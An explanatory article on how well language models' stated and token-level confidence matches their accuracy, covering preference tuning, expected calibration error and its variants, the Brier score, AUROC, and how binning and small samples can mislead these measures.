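# Calibration error in language models, and whether correcting it after preference tuning costs accuracy or conversation quality

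## What confidence and preference tuning mean in a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a question, it writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over all possible next tokens. To judge how far to trust the answer, people need a confidence, which is a number from 0 to 1 that they can read as the model's probability of being correct. Calibration is how closely that number matches how often the model is right.

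*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked Henry Feilden's occupation and answers "architect", though Feilden was a politician. Suppose the user had also asked how confident the model was on a scale from 0 to 10. A reply of 9 would have given the user good reason to act on the wrong answer, while a 3 might have led them to check it.

On its own, that exchange proves little. A calibrated model that puts 0.9 on many answers should get about one in ten of them wrong, and Feilden could be the one. Calibration is a property of many answers together:

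$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

If a model assigns a confidence of 0.9 to a hundred answers and ninety are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only sixty are right, it is overconfident, and if ninety-eight are right, it is underconfident. A model can be overconfident at one level and underconfident at another, so researchers usually summarize its calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence.

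Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that gets one question in five right and always states 20% confidence is perfectly calibrated but not much use. A model that gets 95% right is accurate, but it is badly calibrated if it always states 70%. Neither model's confidence helps a user tell a right answer from a wrong one, because it is the same for every answer. The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination. Researchers measure it with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

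### From pretraining to preference tuning

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each next token in a very large body of text. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of that probability. The resulting base model continues text well but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then uses the same loss to train the model to reproduce example answers, minimizing $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$.

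Writing good example answers is slow, and comparing two answers is easier. Preference tuning exploits that. People, or a model standing in for them, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. In the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these pairs first train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. It usually starts as a copy of the SFT model with the output layer swapped for one that produces one number. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, write its standard loss as

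$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\big)\Big],$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $R$ the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, $\sigma$ gives 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. With the scores the other way round the loss is 1.70, and training pushes hard to reverse them. In the statistical model behind the formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, the 0.82 is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer.

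This loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so a score of 2.0 is not a grade on an absolute scale or a probability that the answer is correct. The labels also record only which answer raters preferred. When raters cannot tell a true answer from a false one, the reward model learns whatever else influenced their choice.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) then trains the chat model against the score. Starting from its SFT version, the model writes an answer, and the reward model scores the finished text. A further network, the critic, estimates what score to expect. Comparing the score with that expectation gives each token an advantage $A_t$, which is positive where things went better than expected. PPO maximizes

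$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability before the update. Tokens from better-than-expected answers become more likely, and the rest less so. The clipping keeps each step small: with $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good answer earns nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model, since a model that chases the score alone may find odd text that the reward model happens to overrate.

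Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. It rests on a fact about the goal just described, a high reward minus a drift penalty of weight $\beta$. The ideal model for that goal gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the SFT model that serves as reference. Solving for the reward gives

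$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

The extra term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when the pairwise loss subtracts one score from the other. DPO puts the log-ratio where $R$ stood and trains the chat model on the preference pairs directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

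Preference tuning raises the probability of chosen answers relative to the reference model and lowers that of rejected ones. The tuned model still contains an implicit reward model, because anyone can compute the log-ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's for any answer.

Neither method's training objective has a term for confidence. If an answer ends with "Confidence: 9", the reward model scores the 9 as part of the answer's text. Leng and colleagues found that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that state higher confidence.

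Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with an automatic check. In the simplest version, a correct final answer gets a reward of 1 and any other answer gets 0. This reward doesn't depend on raters' preferences, but it doesn't measure confidence either, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

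### Ways of obtaining a confidence

A natural measure of a model's confidence on a multiple-choice question is the probability it gives the option letter. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, end the prompt with "Answer:" and take the probabilities that the model continues with A, B, C or D. These seldom sum to 1, because the model might also begin with "The" or "Sure". Dividing each by their total normalizes them. A free-text answer has no option letter, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which keeps a long answer from scoring low just for its length.

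Some commercial providers withhold token probabilities. Models that reason before they answer raise another difficulty, which Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) traced in Qwen3 models in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. The reasoning settles the choice before the model writes its answer letter, so the letter's probability is near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

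Another approach is to show the model a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is correct. The confidence, called P(True), is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no"; *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) writes this as P(Yes)/(P(Yes) + P(No)). A model that assigns 0.6 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no" has a P(True) of 0.75. The method works for any answer, including one the model would not have given. The values for competing answers don't have to sum to 1, so "architect" and "politician" can both have a P(True) above 0.5 for the same question.

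The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Verbalized confidence is the level that the model states in words or digits in its reply, and measuring it requires no access to the model's internals. Leng and colleagues prompt for the answer first and then for a rating from 0 to 10. Their prompt asks for confidence in the "accuracy or helpfulness" of the response, which works for an arithmetic problem but is rather vague for a request for advice.

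The evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence does not report its internal estimate of accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy, which a simple linear readout can recover. However, the pattern of activity that governs the stated number is almost unrelated to that estimate (a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation). In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Zhao and colleagues replaced wrong answers such as "architect" before the model gave its confidence, and measured how far its internal leaning towards high numbers fell. The true answer ("politician") lowered it by 8.50 on average, a plausible error ("priest") by 7.71, and an unrelated phrase of similar length ("board game") by 8.68. The model's confidence therefore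 depended on whether the answer was its own, and hardly at all on whether it was true. The experiment covers only this small model and cases of confident error, so it cannot show that larger models work the same way.

A user can also ask the model the same question several times and count how often it gives the same answer. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a general framework for models whose internals users can't access, with three steps: prompting for a stated confidence, sampling several responses, and aggregating them. Sampling requires a separate generation for each response. With free text, a person or another model must also decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing.

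People mostly express doubt in words like "probably" and "might", and a model's hedges can also serve as a measure of confidence once each is given a number. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected 115 such expressions from studies in psychology and decision science, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. "Impossible" is 0, "tossup" is 0.50 and "definite" is 0.99, and they take the mean when an answer contains several hedges. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, these human values separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, and worse than chance for GPT-4o on grade-school arithmetic. Models use these words differently from people, and "possible" often goes with much less uncertainty when it comes from a model. Duan and colleagues therefore use each model's record of right and wrong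 answers to fit a separate value for each word.

The form of the request also affects how much confidence a model expresses. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), the model wrongly expressed certainty in uncertain situations 14% of the time when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to pick a number.

The methods can give very different confidence values for the same answer. Suppose the Feilden question is multiple choice, with the options (A) politician, (B) architect, (C) priest and (D) engineer. The figures here are invented but plausible. If the user requires the letter immediately, the model gives A a probability of 0.15, B 0.42, C 0.14 and D 0.09, with the remaining 0.20 on other tokens. Dividing B's probability by the letters' total of 0.80 gives a normalized confidence in "architect" of about 0.53. If the user asks the model to state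 its confidence, it writes 9 out of 10, or 0.9. If the user runs the question ten times and lets the model reason briefly each time, it answers "architect" seven times, "politician" twice and "priest" once, which gives "architect" a confidence of 0.7.

| Method | What it records | Confidence in "architect" |
|---|---|---|
| Option-letter probability, normalized | 0.42 out of 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Verbalized confidence | "9" on a scale from 0 to 10 | 0.9 |
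| Agreement among samples | 7 of 10 answers | 0.7 |

The three confidence figures differ even though none was miscalculated. If the ten samples had been only answer letters drawn from the model's probabilities, their agreement would have approached 0.53 as the number of samples grew. Here, the reasoning in the samples changed the agreement. The stated 9 is text that the model generated because similar numbers tend to follow similar answers. Only testing on many questions can show which of the three to trust, and the result may differ between models. A claim that a model "is calibrated" is incomplete unless it names the method used to measure confidence.

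### Stated confidence against the model's own probabilities

In 2023, asking preference-tuned models for their confidence seemed to work better than using their conditional probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) prompted ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and other models for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. On three sets of short factual questions (TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA), the stated probabilities were usually better calibrated than the models' conditional probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. This suggested that preference tuning could distort a model's probabilities but leave it able to say how reliable it was.

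Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with probabilities estimated from agreement among ten samples, not with token probabilities read directly. Claude 1 was an exception to their finding on SciQ and TruthfulQA, and results for Llama-2-70B-Chat were mixed. The questions were short and factual, so the results are weak evidence about essays, advice or long chains of reasoning.

Later work cuts against a general rule. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans 57 subjects. They computed the ECE of the option-letter probabilities in one experiment and of three other kinds of confidence in a second. They did not set the two experiments against each other, but the figures for the tuned models in their normal chat format allow it:

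| Tuned model | Option letter | P(True) | Stated percentage | Worded scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

In every row, both forms of stated confidence have a larger error than the option letter. The design is harder on stated confidence, though, because the models had to rate each of the four options as if it were their own answer, and three of the four are wrong. A model that gave 100% confidence to every option would have an ECE of 0.75, and several of the stated percentages have an ECE close to that. Option-letter probabilities add up to at most 1, so they can't all be high at once. Tian and colleagues asked only about the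 model's best guess, which is an easier test and closer to what a user sees.

Kim and Kang kept closer to the original study, using the same confidence prompt on five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets. They held each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. Average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing this text reversed which was better calibrated, token confidence or stated confidence. On average, token confidence had the lower ECE in both contexts, at about 0.31 against 0.43 for stated confidence. Stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.70, discriminated better than token confidence after the bare question (0.57) but worse than token confidence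 after the original prompt (0.76).

Part of the disagreement in the literature may come from where researchers read the probabilities. Kim and Kang cite earlier studies that also disagreed. Ni and colleagues found in 2024 that token probabilities did better on less common questions, while Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among samples did better than stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the scores that models state without special training as clustered on a few values and worse than token probabilities at separating errors from correct answers.

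Most of these experiments used small open models, while the 2023 result came from much larger commercial ones. Scale has not eliminated the problem. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited leading models from six laboratories and found that they routinely stated 90 to 100% confidence but were right far less often. OpenAI's model stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's was close to calibrated on the clean version of the task and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. The share of confident wrong answers varied with the grading rules, but a substantial number remained under all of them.

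The 2023 finding shows only that some preference-tuned models, on some questions, can state a confidence that is better calibrated than the frequencies of their own answers. The same may not be true of other models, and plenty of overconfidence remains to be corrected.

### What a correction might cost

Researchers have tried to reduce calibration error by changing the reward model, changing the reward itself, or repairing the finished model. They disagree about whether this makes models worse in other ways. Leng and colleagues report that two modified versions of PPO lower calibration error while keeping accuracy comparable and maintaining scores on conversation benchmarks. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) concludes from a theoretical analysis that, in RLVR, the parameter changes that raise accuracy fundamentally conflict with those that reduce calibration error. Yaldiz and colleagues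 found that RLVR produced more accurate models while SFT produced better-calibrated ones, which they also describe as a trade-off. These findings may not contradict each other, because they concern different kinds of training and different kinds of confidence.

Calibration error can also fall when only accuracy has improved. When Yaldiz and colleagues applied RLVR to a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, rose from 67.5% to 73.7%, and its ECE fell from 29.9 to 24.4 percentage points. Confidence stayed close to 1 throughout, so the gap narrowed because the model got more answers right, and its confidence was no more informative than before. Conversely, a correction can improve the model's confidence estimates but lose some correct answers. Evaluating a correction therefore requires tracking accuracy and confidence separately.

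Conversation quality is harder to measure than accuracy or calibration, because an open-ended request has no answer key. Researchers mostly rely on an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers, and such a judge may give higher scores to answers that sound confident. A model that expresses more doubt could therefore be more useful to the person asking and still score lower. Evaluating a correction means checking both whether the model still answers as many questions correctly and whether it remains as good to talk to.

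## How calibration error is computed and how it can mislead

To measure calibration, researchers give a model questions with known answers and record its confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right. Few test sets contain many answers with a confidence of exactly 0.83, so researchers sort answers with similar confidence into bins and compare averages. The usual recipe follows Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who divided the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins of equal width (15 in their experiments) and computed

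$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\Big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\Big|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, acc is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf is the average confidence of all the bin's answers.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. Five of its answers have a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are right. The other five have a confidence of 0.6, and two of those are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the upper bin and 0.2 in the lower one. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. Some papers print this as 15% or as 15.

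A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. The ten answers give two points, (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.4), both below the diagonal. The ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each point weighted by its number of answers. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, so a large gap might come from three answers out of a thousand. They therefore print a histogram of the model's confidence above each diagram.

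Their best-known pair of diagrams compares two image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The average confidence of LeNet, a small network with an older design, was close to its accuracy. ResNet, a 110-layer network, was more accurate but far too confident. LeNet's ECE was 4.9%, and ResNet's was 16.5%.

### A perfect ECE with useless confidence

Suppose a second model also gets six of the ten questions right but always gives a confidence of 0.6. All its answers fall in one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.6, so its ECE is 0, which is better than the first model's. But its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check, because it is the same for every answer. With the first model, a user who checked only the five answers at 0.6 would find three of the four mistakes.

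AUROC measures this difference. The first model's six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the lower in 2, and the same in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. The second model's pairs are all ties, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving every confidence would leave it unchanged, so it doesn't measure calibration.

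The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 0.9 confidence, a right answer contributes 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81; at 0.6, they contribute 0.16 and 0.36. The first model's total is 2.25 over ten answers, for a Brier score of 0.225. The second model scores 0.24, which is slightly worse because lower is better.

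The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the model gives it confidence $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. A model with a 70% chance of being right expects a score of 0.21 if it gives 0.7 and 0.25 if it gives 0.9. This property also makes such scores attractive as training rewards.

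ECE is not a proper scoring rule, so it does not reliably favor true probabilities over misreported ones. If a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the rest, it could report 0.6 for every question and still be perfectly calibrated. On a finite test, misreporting can even produce a lower ECE. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) shows that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities still has an ECE of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ forecasts, through chance alone, while one who misreports strategically can reach 0. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), every previously known calibration measure had some version of this problem.

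For answers grouped by their exact confidence, the Brier score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}}.$$

Group $k$ has $n_k$ answers with confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and $\bar a$ is the accuracy over all answers. The calibration term is like ECE but with squared gaps. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Outcome uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, and is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

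The table below applies this to the ten answers. In every row the same six are right, and only the confidences differ.

| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
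| 0.95 and 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.073 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.273 | 0.71 |

The third row shows what a good correction would achieve, with no calibration error and all the discrimination intact. Its ECE is zero, the same as for the constant 0.6. The fourth row shows that the Brier score can also mislead when used alone. That model is so overconfident that it scores worse than the constant, even though its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as in the first row. A researcher who replaced its confidence with 0.6 everywhere could report improvements in both ECE and Brier score, despite removing all information about which answers are more likely to be right.

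Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried this trick on a popular image classifier that was right on 85.14% of 40,000 test photographs. They gave every prediction the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy on 10,000 other photographs. ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, and accuracy didn't change because the predicted categories stayed the same. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales all the model's scores by one number, lowered ECE only to 2.59%. But the trick worsened the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.275, while temperature scaling improved it to 0.220. They computed the Brier score over all 1,000 image categories, which is a stricter test than the right-or-wrong version in the table above. They add that AUROC would also detect that the confidence was constant.

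A serious method could do something similar less obviously, by pushing most confidences towards the average accuracy. Readers could not detect this from accuracy and ECE alone, but Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers, including early work on language models, that reported little else.

### When accuracy rises and confidence stays put

Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is 0.35. After further training, it is right 75% of the time but still gives every answer a confidence of 0.95. Its ECE falls to 0.20, a drop of more than 40%, and its Brier score falls from 0.363 to 0.228. Only the AUROC, which stays at 0.5, and the unchanged average confidence show that the model has not become any better at judging its own answers.

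Preference tuning and corrections to it can both change ECE by changing accuracy. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so each point of accuracy gained lowers ECE by a point if confidence stays the same. Users benefit, because a confidence of 0.95 is less misleading than before, but it is a mistake to credit this improvement to a calibration method.

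Yaldiz and colleagues provide enough detail to separate the two effects. The small Qwen3 model that showed this pattern on CommonsenseQA also answered OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions that they kept out of training:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 78.8 | 19.0 | 97.8 |
| After RLVR | 86.2 | 11.5 | 97.7 |
| After SFT | 79.2 | 4.6 | 83.8 |

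The last column, which is not in the paper, is the sum of accuracy and ECE. This sum is an upper limit on average confidence, because ECE can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. For an overconfident model, the limit is usually close to the true value. After RLVR, accuracy rose by 7.4 points and ECE fell by 7.5, so the sum hardly changed. SFT barely changed accuracy but lowered average confidence to 83.8% or less. A reader who saw only ECE would see a moderate improvement from RLVR and a large one from SFT, but not that they differ in kind.

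A direct way to check is to report the signed calibration bias. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) define it as accuracy minus average confidence, so a negative value indicates overconfidence. In the ten-answer example it is 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15. The sign shows when a correction has overshot, which ECE can miss because a model that goes from 0.15 overconfident to 0.15 underconfident has the same ECE before and after. The bias can't replace ECE, because a model that is 0.2 overconfident on half its answers and 0.2 underconfident on the rest has a bias of 0 and an ECE of 0.2.

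High accuracy also makes ECE less informative. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that a predictor with uniformly high confidence can have a deceptively low ECE when it is usually right. If a model always reports 100% confidence and gets 97% of answers right, its ECE is only 0.03, even though it is completely certain of every wrong answer. Guo and colleagues found ECEs below 1% on just two of their datasets, where the models were wrong only 2 to 3% of the time. The ratio of ECE to error rate was about the same on those two datasets as on the others. A correction is therefore easier to judge on questions that the model often gets wrong.

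### What the variants add

ECE averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over all answers, and a gap of 0.4 counts twice as much as a gap of 0.2. Each of its main variants changes one of these two choices.

Root-mean-square calibration error squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. Suppose one model is off by 0.1 everywhere, while another is perfectly calibrated on 80% of its answers and off by 0.5 on the rest. Both have an ECE of 0.1, but their root-mean-square errors are 0.10 and 0.22. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer the root-mean-square version because extreme miscalibration tends to do more harm in practice. Guo and colleagues also report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. It suits high-risk uses, but a nearly empty bin can determine the result.

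Class-wise ECE measures calibration separately for each possible answer. On a multiple-choice test, researchers compare the probabilities the model gave option A with how often A was correct, do the same for the other options, and average the results. This can reveal a bias towards particular letters. For example, suppose a model always puts 0.7 on its choice in a two-option test. It chooses A on half the questions and is right on 50% of those, and it chooses B on the other half and is right on 90%. Overall it is right 70% of the time, so its ordinary ECE is 0, but its class-wise ECE is 0.2. Class-wise ECE requires a fixed list of options, so it doesn't apply to free-text answers.

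*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) found a large difference of this kind on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the past accuracy of its bin, cut ordinary ECE from 0.067 to 0.015. The error computed separately for each category fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. Histogram binning had adjusted the same pooled averages that ECE measures.

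Another variant puts the same number of answers in each bin. Neural networks tend to give high confidences, so with equal-width bins, one or two crowded bins at the top can determine the whole result while lower bins are almost empty. Equal-count bins divide the crowded range more finely. In Nixon and colleagues' tests, they also gave more consistent rankings of repair methods as the number of bins varied from 10 to 50, with a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.37 for equal-width bins.

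The names of these variants are used inconsistently, so a reader has to check the formula. Nixon and colleagues' "adaptive calibration error" uses equal-size bins and averages over classes, while Yaldiz and colleagues use the same name for equal-size bins alone. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) reports that static calibration error, another of Nixon and colleagues' measures, is calculated one way in their paper and another way in widely used code.

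The choice of error measure can also change which repair method ranks first. Nixon and colleagues ranked eight methods on one image classifier under 32 versions of the error. Temperature scaling ranked first under ordinary ECE but third under class-wise ECE, where class-wise histogram binning ranked first. Under ordinary ECE, class-wise histogram binning ranked sixth. Methods tend to do well on the measure that most resembles what they optimize, so a good result on a single metric is weak evidence for a method.

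### Bins, small samples and round numbers

Binning can make a model look better calibrated than it is, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. Nixon and colleagues constructed an extreme case with 1,000 predictions. The model gives a confidence of 0.52 to 450 predictions, all wrong, and 0.58 to the other 550, all right. With ten bins, all the predictions fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where average confidence is 0.553 and accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. With twenty bins, the two groups fall in different bins and the ECE is 0.465.

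In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. To test how much this matters in practice, they recalibrated an ImageNet classifier with a standard scaling method and measured its root-mean-square calibration error on 25,000 photographs, using different numbers of bins. Fifteen bins gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that. They found similar results for ordinary ECE.

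Small samples, by contrast, bias the estimate upward. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers a confidence of 0.8. On average 16 will be right, but in any one test the number might be 14 or 18, and the observed accuracy will differ from 80% by about 7 points on average. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap, so chance differences in either direction add to the total. With 200 answers in the bin, the average difference shrinks to about 2 points.

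Roelofs and colleagues used simulation to measure how much ECE overstates calibration error on small samples. They generated data from a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences resembled those of a real image classifier, drew 200 predictions at a time, and computed ECE with 15 equal-width bins. Across a million repetitions, ECE was consistently large even though the true calibration error was zero. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so the better a correction works, the more of the remaining ECE is noise. On a small test set, ECE won't get near 0 however well calibrated the model is. The noise is smaller for a model whose answers all fall in one bin, so small samples also favour constant confidence.

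More bins reduce cancellation but leave fewer answers in each. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test set, and that bins holding equal numbers of answers give less biased estimates than bins of equal width. Their method keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. They also used each measure to choose among three repair methods for ten image classifiers. Standard ECE led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true calibration error for three classifiers, and the new method did so for seven.

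Another remedy, which Kumar and colleagues took from weather forecasting, subtracts the error that chance alone would produce. For a group of $n_k$ answers with accuracy $a_k$, it subtracts $a_k(1-a_k)/(n_k-1)$ from the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 20 answers a confidence of 0.8 and 14 are right, the squared gap is 0.010 and the correction is 0.011. The correction is larger than the squared gap, so a ten-point gap in 20 answers is no evidence of miscalibration.

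Verbalized confidence is harder to bin because models tend to repeat a few values. If confidence is given in whole numbers from 0 to 10 and the scale is divided into ten equal-width bins, every value from 1 to 9 falls exactly on a boundary. Guo and colleagues' formula puts a 9, or 0.9, in the bin below the boundary, while Tan and colleagues put it in the bin above. Suppose a model gives 9 for half its answers and is right on 96% of them, and gives 10 for the rest and is right on 84%. Under Guo and colleagues' rule, the 9s and 10s are in separate bins and the ECE is 0.11. Under Tan and colleagues' rule, they share a bin, their errors partly cancel, and the ECE is 0.05.

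Equal-size bins don't help here. If a model states 95% confidence for 70% of its answers, ten equal-size bins must split those answers arbitrarily among several bins, which adds noise. It is better to treat each stated value as its own group. Overconfidence at one value then can't cancel underconfidence at another, although the measured accuracy for a rarely stated value will still be noisy. Bunching also limits AUROC, because answers with the same stated confidence are tied. If a model states 95% almost every time, its confidence does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, whatever its ECE.

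### Measures without bins

Some of ECE's problems remain even with unlimited data and no bins. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives an example in which a tiny change to the predictions greatly increases ECE. Suppose a model is always right on half the questions, always wrong on the other half, and assigns 0.5 confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is 0. If its confidence changes to 0.501 on the questions it gets right and 0.499 on the rest, its exact ECE rises to 0.499. The change also makes the confidences more informative, raising AUROC from 0.5 to 1.

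*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes a more stable target: how far the confidences would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. In the example that distance is at most 0.001. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, turned the idea into a practical measure. In place of bins, they average the difference between outcome and confidence over nearby answers, with closer answers counting more:

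$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\sigma(t, f_i)\,(y_i - f_i)\right| dt.$$

Here $f_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $K_\sigma$ is a bell-shaped weight of width $\sigma$ around the confidence level $t$. Because the weights fall off gradually, a small shift in confidence changes the result only slightly. The method chooses $\sigma$ automatically from the data. In one example, 15-bin ECE was 0.161 and the smooth version was 0.138.

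Researchers have begun to use smooth ECE on language models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) fixes the smoothing width $\sigma$ at 0.05 to keep the results comparable with older work. The guarantee is loose at that width, because the smooth error can be up to 21 times the distance from calibration. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) instead compare each answer with those that have neighbouring confidences. They find that the result approximates the true ECE better than binned estimates do, but note that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of ECE without some assumption about the data.

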